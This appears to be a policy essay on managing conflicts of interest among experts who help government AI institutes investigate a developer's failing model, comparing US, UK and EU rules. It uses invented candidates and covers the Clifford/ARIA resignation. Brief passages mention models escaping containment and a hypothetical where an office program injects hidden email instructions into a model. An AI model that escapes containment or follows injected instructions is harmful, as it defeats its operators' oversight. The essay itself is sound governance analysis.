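The rule applies to particular matters that involve specific parties, such as an investigation of one company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), an employee has a "covered relationship" with any organisation she has worked for in the past year, including as a consultant or contractor. She also has one with members of her household, relatives she is close to, anyone she does business with beyond ordinary shopping, and the employers of her spouse, parents and children.

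If one of these is a party to the matter, she has to ask whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. If so, she should stay out of it unless her agency authorises her to take part. For a former employer, this restriction lasts a year after she resigned, so the alumna has four months left.

In one of the regulations' examples of how to apply the test, an official who tests a contractor's aircraft electronics learns that his adult child has joined the contractor's human resources department. He can reasonably continue because the child's job has nothing to do with the electronics. In another example, an official is testing a jet engine made by a division that her lifelong best friend runs. Friendship is not a covered relationship, but under the rule, employees should apply the same test to anything else that might raise doubts, and she could reasonably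 conclude that she should stop. Many AI researchers have friends at several developers, so interviewers should ask about close friends on the team that built the failing model.

This rule gives an expert no credit for a reputation for honesty. It also does not count her political, religious or moral views against her, so it probably would not exclude someone just for saying publicly that AI companies are reckless.

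The rule fits a rival's staff less well. B is not a party to an investigation of A, so a job at B does not automatically trigger the rule, even though a reasonable person would have doubts. The agency would have to rely on the general provision that covers the best friend.

### Authorising someone to take part anyway

An agency can authorise the alumna to participate if the government's interest in her doing so outweighs the concern that a reasonable person might question the integrity of the agency's work. The regulations list six factors the agency may consider.

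| Factor | Alumna after selling her shares (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nature of the relationship | She worked for A until eight months ago and still knows people there |
| Effect on the other party's finances | Large, because a bad finding could force A to withdraw its model |
| Her role and how much discretion it gives her | Small if she explains old design choices, large if she names the cause |
| Sensitivity of the matter | Very high |
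| Difficulty of giving the work to someone else | High for the history of the model, low for most of the testing |
| Changes to her duties that would reduce doubts | Other people could choose the tests and write the findings |

The regulations give two examples of how an agency might treat an employee with a conflict. In one, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission is assigned to investigate his recent employer, a brokerage house, for insider trading. He has cut all financial ties, but the investigation is so sensitive that the agency may be unable to authorise him to take part. It might still let him review one of the firm's routine filings. In the other, a tax official near the end of a long audit of a company learns that her child has taken a management job there. The agency might let her finish, because nobody else knows the case well and other officials will review the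 result.

The alumna's case is as sensitive as the first example, and she has some of the scarce knowledge in the second. The agency would find it hard to justify letting her investigate A without restrictions. It could more easily authorise her to explain how A built the earlier versions, with institute staff checking what she says.

The agency should specify those tasks in the authorisation, because an employee who has been authorised may not later recuse herself over the same concern. The agency cannot use the impartiality rule to excuse a financial interest that section 208 covers. However, a section 208 waiver also satisfies the impartiality rule, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview*.

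### Leaving payments and ethics pledges

A longer ban applies if the former employer gave the expert special treatment when she left for government. Under 5 CFR 2635.503, an employee must stay out of matters in which her former employer is a party for two years after receiving a "covered payment", which older editions called an extraordinary payment. A covered payment is anything worth more than $10,000 that the employer decided to give her after learning that she might take a government job, unless it was part of a qualifying programme. A written programme qualifies if it treats people who join the government no better than anyone else. An unwritten one qualifies if the employer has made similar payments to people who left for other reasons.

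Developers could trigger this ban while trying to help. Suppose the secondee resigns from A to join the institute, and A lets all her RSUs vest at once so she can sell them. If A does this as a special favour, the $1,000,000 is a covered payment and she cannot investigate A for two years. If A's written policy gives the same early vesting to everyone who leaves, the ban does not apply. A payment that arrives after she starts work may also count as outside pay under section 209.

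Agencies can waive the two-year ban. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Seeking Other Employment* (2017) reproduces an earlier version of the waiver, which required a written finding that the payment was too small to make a reasonable person doubt the employee's impartiality. That finding would be hard to justify for a payment of a million dollars.

Some presidents have added an ethics pledge. According to the Office of Government Ethics, one earlier version kept appointees away from former employers and clients for two years. President Trump revoked President Biden's pledge in January 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. An agency should check whether a pledge is in force before making an appointment, but these pledges have mainly covered political appointees. The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* describes the Obama pledge as required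 of certain presidential and vice-presidential appointees, which would leave out most engineers who come for three weeks.

### How recusal fails in an incident

Recusal works well when an official has many duties and a conflict affects only a few of them. But a surge expert usually comes in to work on one company's model, and the conflict concerns that same company.

If the recusal is too wide, the investigation loses the knowledge it needs. If an institute hired the secondee but kept her out of "all matters involving A", its investigators could spend two days looking for a log that she could find in a minute. She would be more useful to them if she had stayed at A and served as a witness.

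If the recusal is too narrow, the expert can help her old employer without discussing it by name. The impartiality rule allows this because it covers only matters with specific parties. In one of the regulations' examples, a former employee of a coal-mine operator has received a covered payment. He may not help decide whether the company must restore a particular site, but he may help draft legislation on restoring all coal mines. Similarly, once the alumna had sold her shares, she could help draft an emergency safety rule for every frontier developer. If she proposed a testing method that A already used and B would need six months to build, the rule would favour A even if she thought it was the best method.

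Recusal can also fail because nobody checks it. US federal employees usually do not have to put a recusal in writing, although the regulations advise that doing so is often prudent. During an incident, people add colleagues to group chats, forward draft findings and ask quick questions in corridors. A month later, it may be impossible to show whether the expert stayed out.

### Dividing the work into five steps

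The institute can divide the work on an incident into five steps and decide which of them each person may do, instead of making a single decision about whether an expert may take part. The steps are explaining how the system works, proposing possible causes, testing them, judging which cause the evidence supports and deciding how to respond. Bias in an early step does less harm if people without the same ties carry out the later ones.

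Suppose the secondee says the failures began because another team removed a data filter in March. She may be right, but this explanation would also clear the training run she helped to plan. An institute engineer can test the last version A saved before it removed the filter. If that version fails just as often, her explanation is wrong. If it works normally, the filter is only one of several changes that could have caused the failures, and the engineer has to test the others, including the training run she helped to plan.

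| Candidate (invented) | Explain the system | Propose causes | Test them | Judge the cause | Decide the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee from A | Yes, as a witness who stays at A | Yes, in her witness statement | No | No | No |
| Alumna, after selling her shares | Yes, for versions from before she left | Yes | Yes, under supervision | No | No |
| Employee of rival B | No, because they have never worked on it | Yes, from the model's public behaviour | Yes, on the public model only | No | No |
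| Academic, after declining A's job offer | No | Yes | Yes, if others can repeat the tests | No | No |

Supervision depends on the candidate. Two institute engineers should question the secondee together and ask her to list everything A changed, not only the changes she thinks matter. They can compare her list with A's records and the alumna's account of how the team used to work. The institute should collect possible causes from people outside A before it circulates hers, so that the investigation does not start from her theory.

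The alumna can run tests that institute staff choose, and someone else should repeat the important ones. If she keeps her shares, she should only be a witness, like the secondee. B's employee should use prompts that the institute supplies, because they could otherwise pick the ones most likely to embarrass A. They would also need to come in as a contractor or get a waiver, since section 208 would probably bar them as a government employee. The academic should publish the method and the raw results with the findings, except details that would help attackers.

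None of the four decides the response or judges the cause. Permanent institute staff with no current ties to A should judge the cause, with help from outside experts on retainer who also have no ties to A. Ministers should decide the response. Those who judge the cause should write down their reasons before the draft goes to anyone at A, so that later changes are visible.

Dividing the work requires more people than a single team would, and passing results between them takes time. If A's model were helping attackers get into hospital networks, ministers could not wait for all five steps. They might not need to, because they can restrict a dangerous model on the evidence of harm alone and investigate the cause later.

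It also does not protect the investigation from an expert who leaves something out. If the secondee never mentions a second set of logs, nobody will examine them. The sampling check METR used at OpenAI is a good defence because it starts from events investigators already know about and tests whether the records contain them.

Some causes may also be impossible to test in time. Repeating a flagship model's training could take months, and A may not have saved the version that investigators need. The institute would then judge the cause mostly on what A's people said. It should state this plainly in its report and not present their account as something it has confirmed.

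### A recusal for the alumna

The institute could authorise the alumna for the steps in the table and ask her to sign a recusal from the rest:

> **Recusal (invented)**
>
> From 7 January I will take no part in judging why Developer A's model failed or in deciding how the government responds. I will also stay out of any advice, rule or contract that could affect A differently from other developers, even if it does not name A. I may explain versions of the model that A built before I left, suggest causes and run tests that institute staff have chosen. The deputy head of the investigation, who has no ties to a frontier developer, will check agendas and documents before they reach me and decide doubtful cases. The deputy head will also log the questions I answer, the documents I receive and the meetings I leave. An ethics official will compare this log with my calendar and file-access records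 every evening. We will review these terms on 14 January, or sooner if my interests or tasks change.

The recusal needs a gatekeeper because the alumna cannot decide whether to open a document without first learning something about its contents. The gatekeeper has to understand the investigation well enough to notice when a general discussion starts to affect A, so an administrator from another department would probably miss too much.

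The log also protects the expert. If a newspaper later claims that she softened the findings, the institute can use the log to show which documents she saw and when she left the room. The log does not cover what she says to colleagues over lunch, so they also need to know the restrictions on her role.

### Matt Clifford and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency

In 2026 the British government tried to manage a serious conflict of interest by recusal, but the arrangement collapsed within days of becoming public. Matt Clifford had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, since July 2022, and had also advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI. He then accepted a role at Anthropic that Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes as full-time. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford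 quits ARIA*, he was to manage the company's relations with governments outside North America.

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. They assessed whether he could stay on as chair and in August agreed measures with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop ARIA's information from being used to the company's advantage.

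The appointment became public on 2 September. Anthropic defended the arrangement by saying that ARIA's executive, not its chair, decided on procurement and spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). This was a reasonable point about individual grants, but a chair also leads the board that oversees the executive.

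Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to what she called a "clear conflict of interest". In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether a conflict could ever be too significant to manage through recusal.

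Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan notes that the same facts fit both accounts.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to the government on the day of the announcement. He asked which criteria officials had applied, whether they had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, and whether they would publish their assessments (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

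Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. McDonald set out stricter terms for this period in his letter of 18 September. He may not have listed all of the August measures.

| | August measures that McDonald described | Terms until 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic | Also discussions and decisions on the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic |
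| Information | Safeguards against use to Anthropic's advantage | Also confidentiality for sensitive government information, and limits on what ARIA shares |
| Partnerships with Anthropic | Not mentioned | None allowed |
| Use of his position | Not mentioned | No support for Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile |
| Checks | Officials kept the measures under review | Also a report from ARIA every fortnight, and a briefing for the whole board |

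Neither committee chair accused Clifford of misusing his position, and he was not an incident expert. ARIA could replace him after a normal search, while an institute might find only one person who knew how A had trained its model. Clifford's duties were hard to separate from his new employer's interests because he was responsible for a whole organisation, whereas an institute can give a surge expert a much smaller job.

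The wider recusal is the most useful part of the case for an incident response. The government extended the recusal from decisions that might benefit Anthropic to discussions about the whole sector, where the alumna could also help A without mentioning it. Reports would have to be more frequent than fortnightly, because only one would arrive during a three-week investigation. The ban on partnerships would not carry over, because an institute investigating A has to deal with A every day, whereas ARIA could stop making deals with Anthropic for a few weeks.

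The case also shows how little time a government may have to defend its reasoning. The department had more than a month to prepare before the news came out, and Clifford decided to resign four days later. An institute that borrows someone from A should have a short explanation ready to publish on the day she starts, including what she may not do and who checks that she complies.

### When recusal is not enough

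McDonald said the new terms were a comprehensive framework and that officials would look at ways to strengthen the process. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict becomes too serious for recusal. An official facing that decision in an incident could ask:

- Would the expert be judging her own work, or a company that still employs her?
- Would the recusal remove most of the job?
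- Does she have authority over the people who would check her?
- Would the team have to take her word for something important because nobody else could check it?

The institute should not let the expert judge the cause if she would be judging her own work or her current employer, however good the other answers are. If the answer to any of the other questions is yes, the institute should change her role or find someone else, unless changing who checks her would fix the problem.

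Clifford's conflict was probably too serious for recusal. He had a full-time job representing Anthropic to governments while he led ARIA, a public body that funded a lot of AI research, and avoiding every decision that might affect the company would have taken him away from much of ARIA's work. He had dealt with an earlier interest by selling his shares in the AI company Faculty, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). The conflict with Anthropic came from his job there, so to end it he had to give up one of the two roles.

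A simpler option would be a fixed rule, such as a ban on anyone who has worked for the developer in the past year. Officials could apply it in minutes, and it would treat everyone alike. It would also guard against wishful thinking, because the more officials want an expert, the more easily they can persuade themselves that her conflict is manageable.

But a ban like this would ignore what people had done at A. It would exclude a recruiter who left A 11 months ago and admit the engineer who designed the failing system and left 13 months ago. It could also encourage people to change their legal position without changing their loyalties, such as by moving to a consultancy that worked mainly for A. If the ban also covered the employers of close relatives, the tax official in the regulations' example would have to abandon an audit that only she understood.

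Fixed rules work better when they restrict tasks than when they exclude people. The institute can set a rule before any incident that bars anyone who has a current financial tie to the developer, or who worked on the failing system, from judging the cause or advising on withdrawal. Officials should not be able to waive that rule during a crisis. They can decide case by case who may explain, propose and test, since other people can still catch mistakes at those stages. The secondee could then speak to investigators within hours, and the institute would not have to decide how far to trust her.

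## Rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain leaves most decisions about conflicts of interest to senior officials. Its civil servants are not subject to any equivalent of sections 208 and 209, the American criminal laws on financial interests and outside pay. If the invented incident happened in Britain, Developer A could lawfully keep paying the secondee while she worked at AISI, as long as the department running the institute agreed.

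### How Britain brings in outsiders

UK government departments normally have to recruit civil servants on merit through open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows exceptions for temporary appointments and secondments of up to two years. Departments often reimburse a secondee's employer for her pay. Her secondment agreement should require her to follow the Civil Service Code, whose four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality.

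The Civil Service Management Code requires staff to report shares and business interests that they could benefit through their official position, including those they know their partner or children hold. The department can then tell them to keep, sell or otherwise manage these interests. The alumna would have to report her shares in A, and the department could make her sell them before she started. The department would have no fixed limit like the American $15,000, and no statutory test for a waiver. Corruption is a crime in Britain, but a civil servant who ignored such an instruction would normally face dismissal, not prosecution.

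A minister could also appoint a surge expert directly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024) describes these appointments as usually short-term and advisory, for example to lead a review or advise on a specific subject. The department applies the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies to these appointees. They must declare any private interest, financial or not, that they or their close family hold and that could conflict with their public duties or appear to.

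How people are appointed greatly affects what the public can see of their interests. DSIT publishes registers of interests for members of its boards and committees and for direct ministerial appointees, including AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth. They do not cover the institute's ordinary researchers or seconded engineers, so the public cannot use the registers to find out whether these people own shares in a developer.

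The department could publish more about conflicts of interest. In August 2026 its investment unit, Sovereign AI, published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), a statement on its new managing partner, although she was a civil service appointment and ministers had no part in choosing her. The research agency ARIA (2026) publishes a register of interests that covers its programme directors as well as its board. AISI could publish similar information about its surge experts.

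### Jobs after government

Britain's Business Appointment Rules restrict the jobs people take after they leave government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments handled the most senior cases until the government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission now deals with the most senior civil servants, and the Prime Minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards deals with former ministers. Departments decide most other cases themselves, so DSIT would probably decide a surge expert's case. It can make the expert wait up to two years before starting a job, or bar her from lobbying the government for up to two years.

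These rules have long covered people on secondment to the civil service, except those who return to their employer and stay there for two years. That exception makes sense for an accountant who spends a year at the Treasury, but it would also apply to the secondee, who would go straight back to A after helping to investigate it. DSIT would have to write any restrictions into her secondment agreement before she started.

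### How the government handled Ian Hogarth's shares

Hogarth had invested in several AI companies before June 2023, when he became chair of the taskforce that is now AISI. The government announced that month, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. It also promised regular checks as the taskforce's work developed.

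The terms are in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He agreed them with the department's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant.

| Interest | What Hogarth agreed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera | Sold his shares |
| Faculty | Sold his shares, although the company was outside the taskforce's scope |
| Stability AI | Arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his shares |
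| Other companies in which he held an interest | Stay out of government purchasing decisions about them |
| Plural, the investment firm where he is a partner | Stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope |
| Confidential information from his role | Not share it with outside interests |

The sales used June 2023 prices no matter when they were completed, so Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair, including his own decisions. The UK government later gave Matt Clifford similar terms as an adviser, but let the Permanent Secretary decide whether he could keep any gain.

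Fixing the price is a good solution when private shares are slow to sell, as long as a buyer will agree to it. It also protects the seller if the price falls, unlike Moncef Slaoui's promise to donate the gains on his GSK shares. It would work less well for the alumna, because A is listed and buyers on the stock exchange pay the market price. The department could make her give up any gain, but she would still bear the loss if the price fell before she sold, so she should sell before she starts.

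Britain let Hogarth keep his other job at Plural and relied on him to stay out of some of the firm's decisions. US law is stricter on this point. If he had been a US government employee, section 208 would have treated Plural's financial interests as his own, and he would have needed a waiver to work on anything that directly affected its AI companies.

DSIT first published Hogarth's declaration on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he started. It names the companies in which he held shares but gives no amounts, buyers or sale dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long he kept the shares while in post. Clifford's declaration appeared on the day DSIT answered a freedom of information request for it. With a delay like Hogarth's, the public would not learn of a crisis expert's interests until long after the incident ended.

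### The EU's scientific panel

The EU sets more of its conflict-of-interest rules in advance. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Article 68 of the Act requires the experts to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the panel works, allows up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms.

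Candidates needed a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, and research with proven scientific impact. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) barred them from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one, either when they applied or during their term. The regulation is slightly looser, since it refers to jobs and contracts "which could affect their independence". Neither version has an exception for unpaid leave, so the secondee would be ineligible, as would B's employee.

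The alumna could apply, because the ban covers only current ties. She would have to declare her job at A, since the form covers employment, consultancy and research support from the past five years. She would also have to declare her shares, as they are worth more than €10,000. The form also covers the interests of parents and adult children, which section 208 leaves out.

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions, such as keeping her out of certain meetings, drafts or votes. The panel's rules are therefore strict about employment but flexible about shares, so the alumna could in principle join while keeping all her shares in A.

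The Commission can also exclude members from particular tasks. It usually gives each task to a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors, and must consider possible conflicts when choosing them. If it separately hires a member to evaluate a model and this could compromise a task she already has, it must reassign that task. It can dismiss members who lose their independence and replace them from a reserve list of qualified candidates.

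### Sending an alert

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can also send one if it thinks a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, for example because of the amount of computing used to train it. At least half the members plus one must agree, currently 31 of 60.

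Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's investigative powers or close the alert. It can ask for more information before the two weeks begin. This process would be far too slow in an emergency, but the Office can act without an alert.

A rapporteur who needs documents from a developer can ask the Commission to request them, but a third of the panel must approve, and the AI Office then has two weeks to consider the request. Only the rapporteur and contributors may see what the developer sends. This protects the developer's trade secrets, but it also means that three people judge evidence the other 57 panel members cannot check.

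### The first 60 members

The European Commission opened applications for its AI Scientific Panel on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and announced all 60 members 350 days later, on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, which links to their declarations. Some have worked for developers or investigated them. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton are former OpenAI employees, so a past job at a frontier developer does not disqualify someone. Hjalmar Wijk was one of METR's investigators after the attack on Hugging Face.

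*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that AI companies had spent so much on universities and think tanks that the European Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and had to avoid them altogether. It also warned that developers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024.

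Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, was more worried about expertise. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he objected to the rules that the panel should include at least one expert from each member state and that four-fifths of its members should come from Europe. He accepted that many of the best researchers had grants or contracts from industry, and thought this need not be a problem if enough members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial.

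That is reasonable for a vote of all 60 members, but less reassuring when the Commission gives a task to three of them, because a balanced panel can still produce an unbalanced team. ICCL's approach would avoid this, but it could exclude the academic in the invented case, whose repeatable tests would be useful despite A's grant.

Both critics wrote before the Commission chose the panel's members. In the week it announced them, politicians and campaigners attacked a different appointment. Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, reported that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, would advise the Commission on industrial uses of AI. A spokesperson promised safeguards against a conflict of interest but would not describe them, citing data protection (Bluewin's *New AI advisor to the EU*). The Commission has been less open about this appointment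 than about the panel.

The panel has already worked on real incidents. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss of control and then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. This work came almost three months after the attack on Hugging Face, so it was closer to oversight than to emergency response.

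### Secondment to the Commission

The Commission also borrows staff as seconded national experts, whose employers keep paying them. The employer must normally be a public administration or an international organisation. The Commission can make exceptions for bodies such as non-profit universities, but not for a company like A. Secondments usually last at least six months. Experts must act only in the Commission's interests and report any personal interest that could affect their work. The academic's university might be able to use this route, but probably not in time for a three-week investigation.

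### The three approaches compared

The three systems differ most in how much officials can decide once an incident has begun. British officials have the most freedom and EU officials have the least, at least over who can join the panel. The speeds in this table are rough judgements and leave out the time needed for security clearance.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
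| Basic approach | Criminal ban, with waivers | Senior officials set terms case by case | Independence is a condition of appointment |
| Secondee (invented) | Barred unless she gets a waiver, which would be hard to justify | Could join if the department accepts the risk | Ineligible while A employs her |
| Alumna (invented) | Must sell nearly all her shares or get a waiver, and needs authorisation as a recent employee of A | Could join on agreed terms, probably after selling | Eligible, but the Commission could reject or restrict her |
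| Speed of a decision | One or two days at best for a waiver, often weeks | A day or two | Days to give a sitting member a task; months to appoint someone new |
| What the public can see | Waivers on request, with some details removed | Declarations for some posts, sometimes much later | Names, CVs and declarations online |

The secondee could still give evidence under all three systems without joining the government. The EU panel can hold hearings with outsiders, but must publish who took part and what it concluded.

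For the alumna, the British system is the fastest, but it depends heavily on one person's judgement. The Permanent Secretary would decide whether her conflict was acceptable in the same week the department urgently needed her help. An American official who signs a waiver faces similar pressure, but has to apply a legal test and normally consults the Office of Government Ethics. Britain could add a similar check with little delay by having an ethics official from another department review the terms.

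## Bias that remains without a financial interest

The alumna could sell all her shares in Developer A, turn down any job there and still find it hard to believe that her old team had made a dangerous mistake. Ethics rules deal mainly with money, jobs and close relationships, partly because officials can check those in a day. Other sources of bias are harder to check, and they can also affect the institute's permanent staff, who have to judge the cause.

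### Cultural capture

In the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis, American bank regulators generally adopted the policies that banks wanted, and many may have sincerely believed that those policies were good for the public. The law professor James Kwak (2014) suggested in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that one reason was cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook through shared identity, status and relationships, without any payment.

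Identity matters because people tend to trust members of their own group. Kwak cites an experiment in which trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. Status makes people defer to those they look up to, even on subjects where it is irrelevant. In another experiment, researchers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Relationships make it harder for people to hurt someone they know. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that a friendly meeting at the US Treasury had left him more sympathetic to its officials, and so "corrupted, a little".

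Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," and explained that he worked for the bank's regulator.

Something similar could happen at an AI institute. For example, the institute might receive two explanations for A's failure, one from a famous engineer at A who used to work with half the institute's staff, and the other from a hospital IT manager whom none of them has met. The staff might test the engineer's explanation first and give it more time, and still all say they had judged both on the evidence.

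Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most when an issue is too technical for officials to judge the arguments themselves, because they then have to rely on their impression of the people making them. This describes an AI incident well. But the experiments show only that identity, status and relationships can affect people's behaviour, not that they caused any particular agency decision. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) accepted that this was a serious problem for his theory, since regulators always have several possible reasons for a decision.

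### Motivated reasoning and shared assumptions

Unlike cultural capture, which affects the officials who listen to an expert, motivated reasoning affects the expert herself. She wants a particular answer and unintentionally holds the evidence against it to a higher standard. Suppose the secondee sees two charts. One points to the data filter that another team removed, and she accepts it at once. The other points to her own training run, so she spends the afternoon looking for mistakes. She may well find some, because most charts made in a hurry have a few.

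An investigation can also go wrong when nobody involved prefers a particular answer. People who trained in the same few laboratories may share assumptions that make some causes hard to imagine. In another hypothetical example, A's model is working as designed, but a popular office program has started to pass it instructions hidden in customers' emails. The engineers from A, B and the institute have all spent their careers improving models, so they look for the fault in the training data.

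The institute needs a different remedy for each of these problems. If it replaced the secondee with an engineer from B, nobody on the team would be defending their own work, but the engineer from B would probably overlook the office program too.

### Experiments on taking sides

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can argue for one side and then judge the same question impartially. They gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. No money depended on the answer, and the auditors never met a client.

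The other two experiments each had 112 participants, mostly young adults, who worked in groups of four. One person was buying a company, another was selling it, and each had an adviser. After advising their side on the price, the advisers gave an estimate of the company's value that only the researchers would see. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to that of a panel of accounting and finance professors. One experiment varied how the advisers earned their fee, and the other varied how well they knew their client.

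| Average private estimate | Experiment on pay | Experiment on relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' advisers | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Sellers' advisers | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Midpoint of the two | $13.7 million | $13.9 million |
| Professors | $14 million | $14 million |

The advisers therefore stayed biased even when they had a reason to be accurate, and they underestimated the bias. In the experiment on pay, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the other experiment, 57% of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were.

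Neither how the advisers earned their fee nor whether they got to know the client made a significant difference to their private estimates. The second result is some evidence against Kwak's argument about relationships. However, each experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also spent a few minutes with a stranger, while the alumna may have worked with her team for years.

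The experiments suggest that the institute should choose an expert's first task carefully. If the secondee spends her first day presenting A's explanation to ministers, she will probably find it harder to consider other explanations the next day. The same is true of an institute scientist who has defended a theory on television.

### Whether hoped-for jobs make officials softer

Section 208 covers an official who is negotiating for a job, but not one who only hopes for an offer. Such hopes are realistic in AI, as Matt Clifford's move from ARIA to Anthropic showed. An institute researcher could expect a developer to pay several times a government salary.

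Officials who might later work for a company may go easy on it to please it, or they may be especially rigorous to show their skill. Economists have proposed both theories, and there is evidence for each.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of them later left for private law firms. In cases that ended in damages, these lawyers had won more than their colleagues. The difference was clearest for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of that scale to the 75th percentile went with 28% higher damages, and with small increases in the chance of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

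But the researchers also found some signs of leniency. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who joined these specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when their new firm already employed many former SEC staff.

Patent examiners were more lenient toward firms that later hired them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched decisions on more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners, mostly law firms that filed applications for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them. They were also more lenient toward other firms in the same postal area, where they might have hoped to work, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the patents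 granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that those patents were of lower quality.

Both findings could be true, because the studies made different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another, while Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare the same examiner's treatment of different firms. An official might generally be tougher than her colleagues and still be more lenient toward the company she wants to join.

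SEC lawyers' work is also easier for other people to check than patent examiners' work. The lawyers face an opponent, and the outcomes of their cases are public. Supervisors are supposed to review junior patent examiners' decisions, but often approve them with little scrutiny. An official's rigour can impress a future employer only if someone can see it. This may be why ambition had better effects at the SEC, although neither study tested the idea. If so, an AI institute has a reason to publish its methods and name the people who ran each test, where security allows.

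deHaan and colleagues could not see the investigations that the SEC never turned into cases. A lawyer who quietly dropped one would not appear in their data, just as an investigator who quietly drops a possible cause may leave no trace in a report. Reviewing this research a few years later, Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called it inconclusive on whether job moves had weakened the SEC.

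For the alumna, the more relevant question is whether people who come from industry are softer on it once in government. deHaan and colleagues tested this on a smaller dataset of 195 lawyer-case combinations and found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. That is mildly reassuring, but few SEC lawyers are likely to have been asked to investigate a product they helped build.

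An agency can also become one-sided because of the people it never hires. An article in ProMarket found that none of the SEC enforcement lawyers it identified in 2015 had left to work for the firms that traditionally sue companies on behalf of shareholders, and only five of those identified in 2019 had come from such work. The article suggested this could be a sign of cultural capture. An AI institute could similarly count how many of its staff have worked for developers and how many for hospitals, regulators or others who have to deal with the harm.

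### What AI researchers have found

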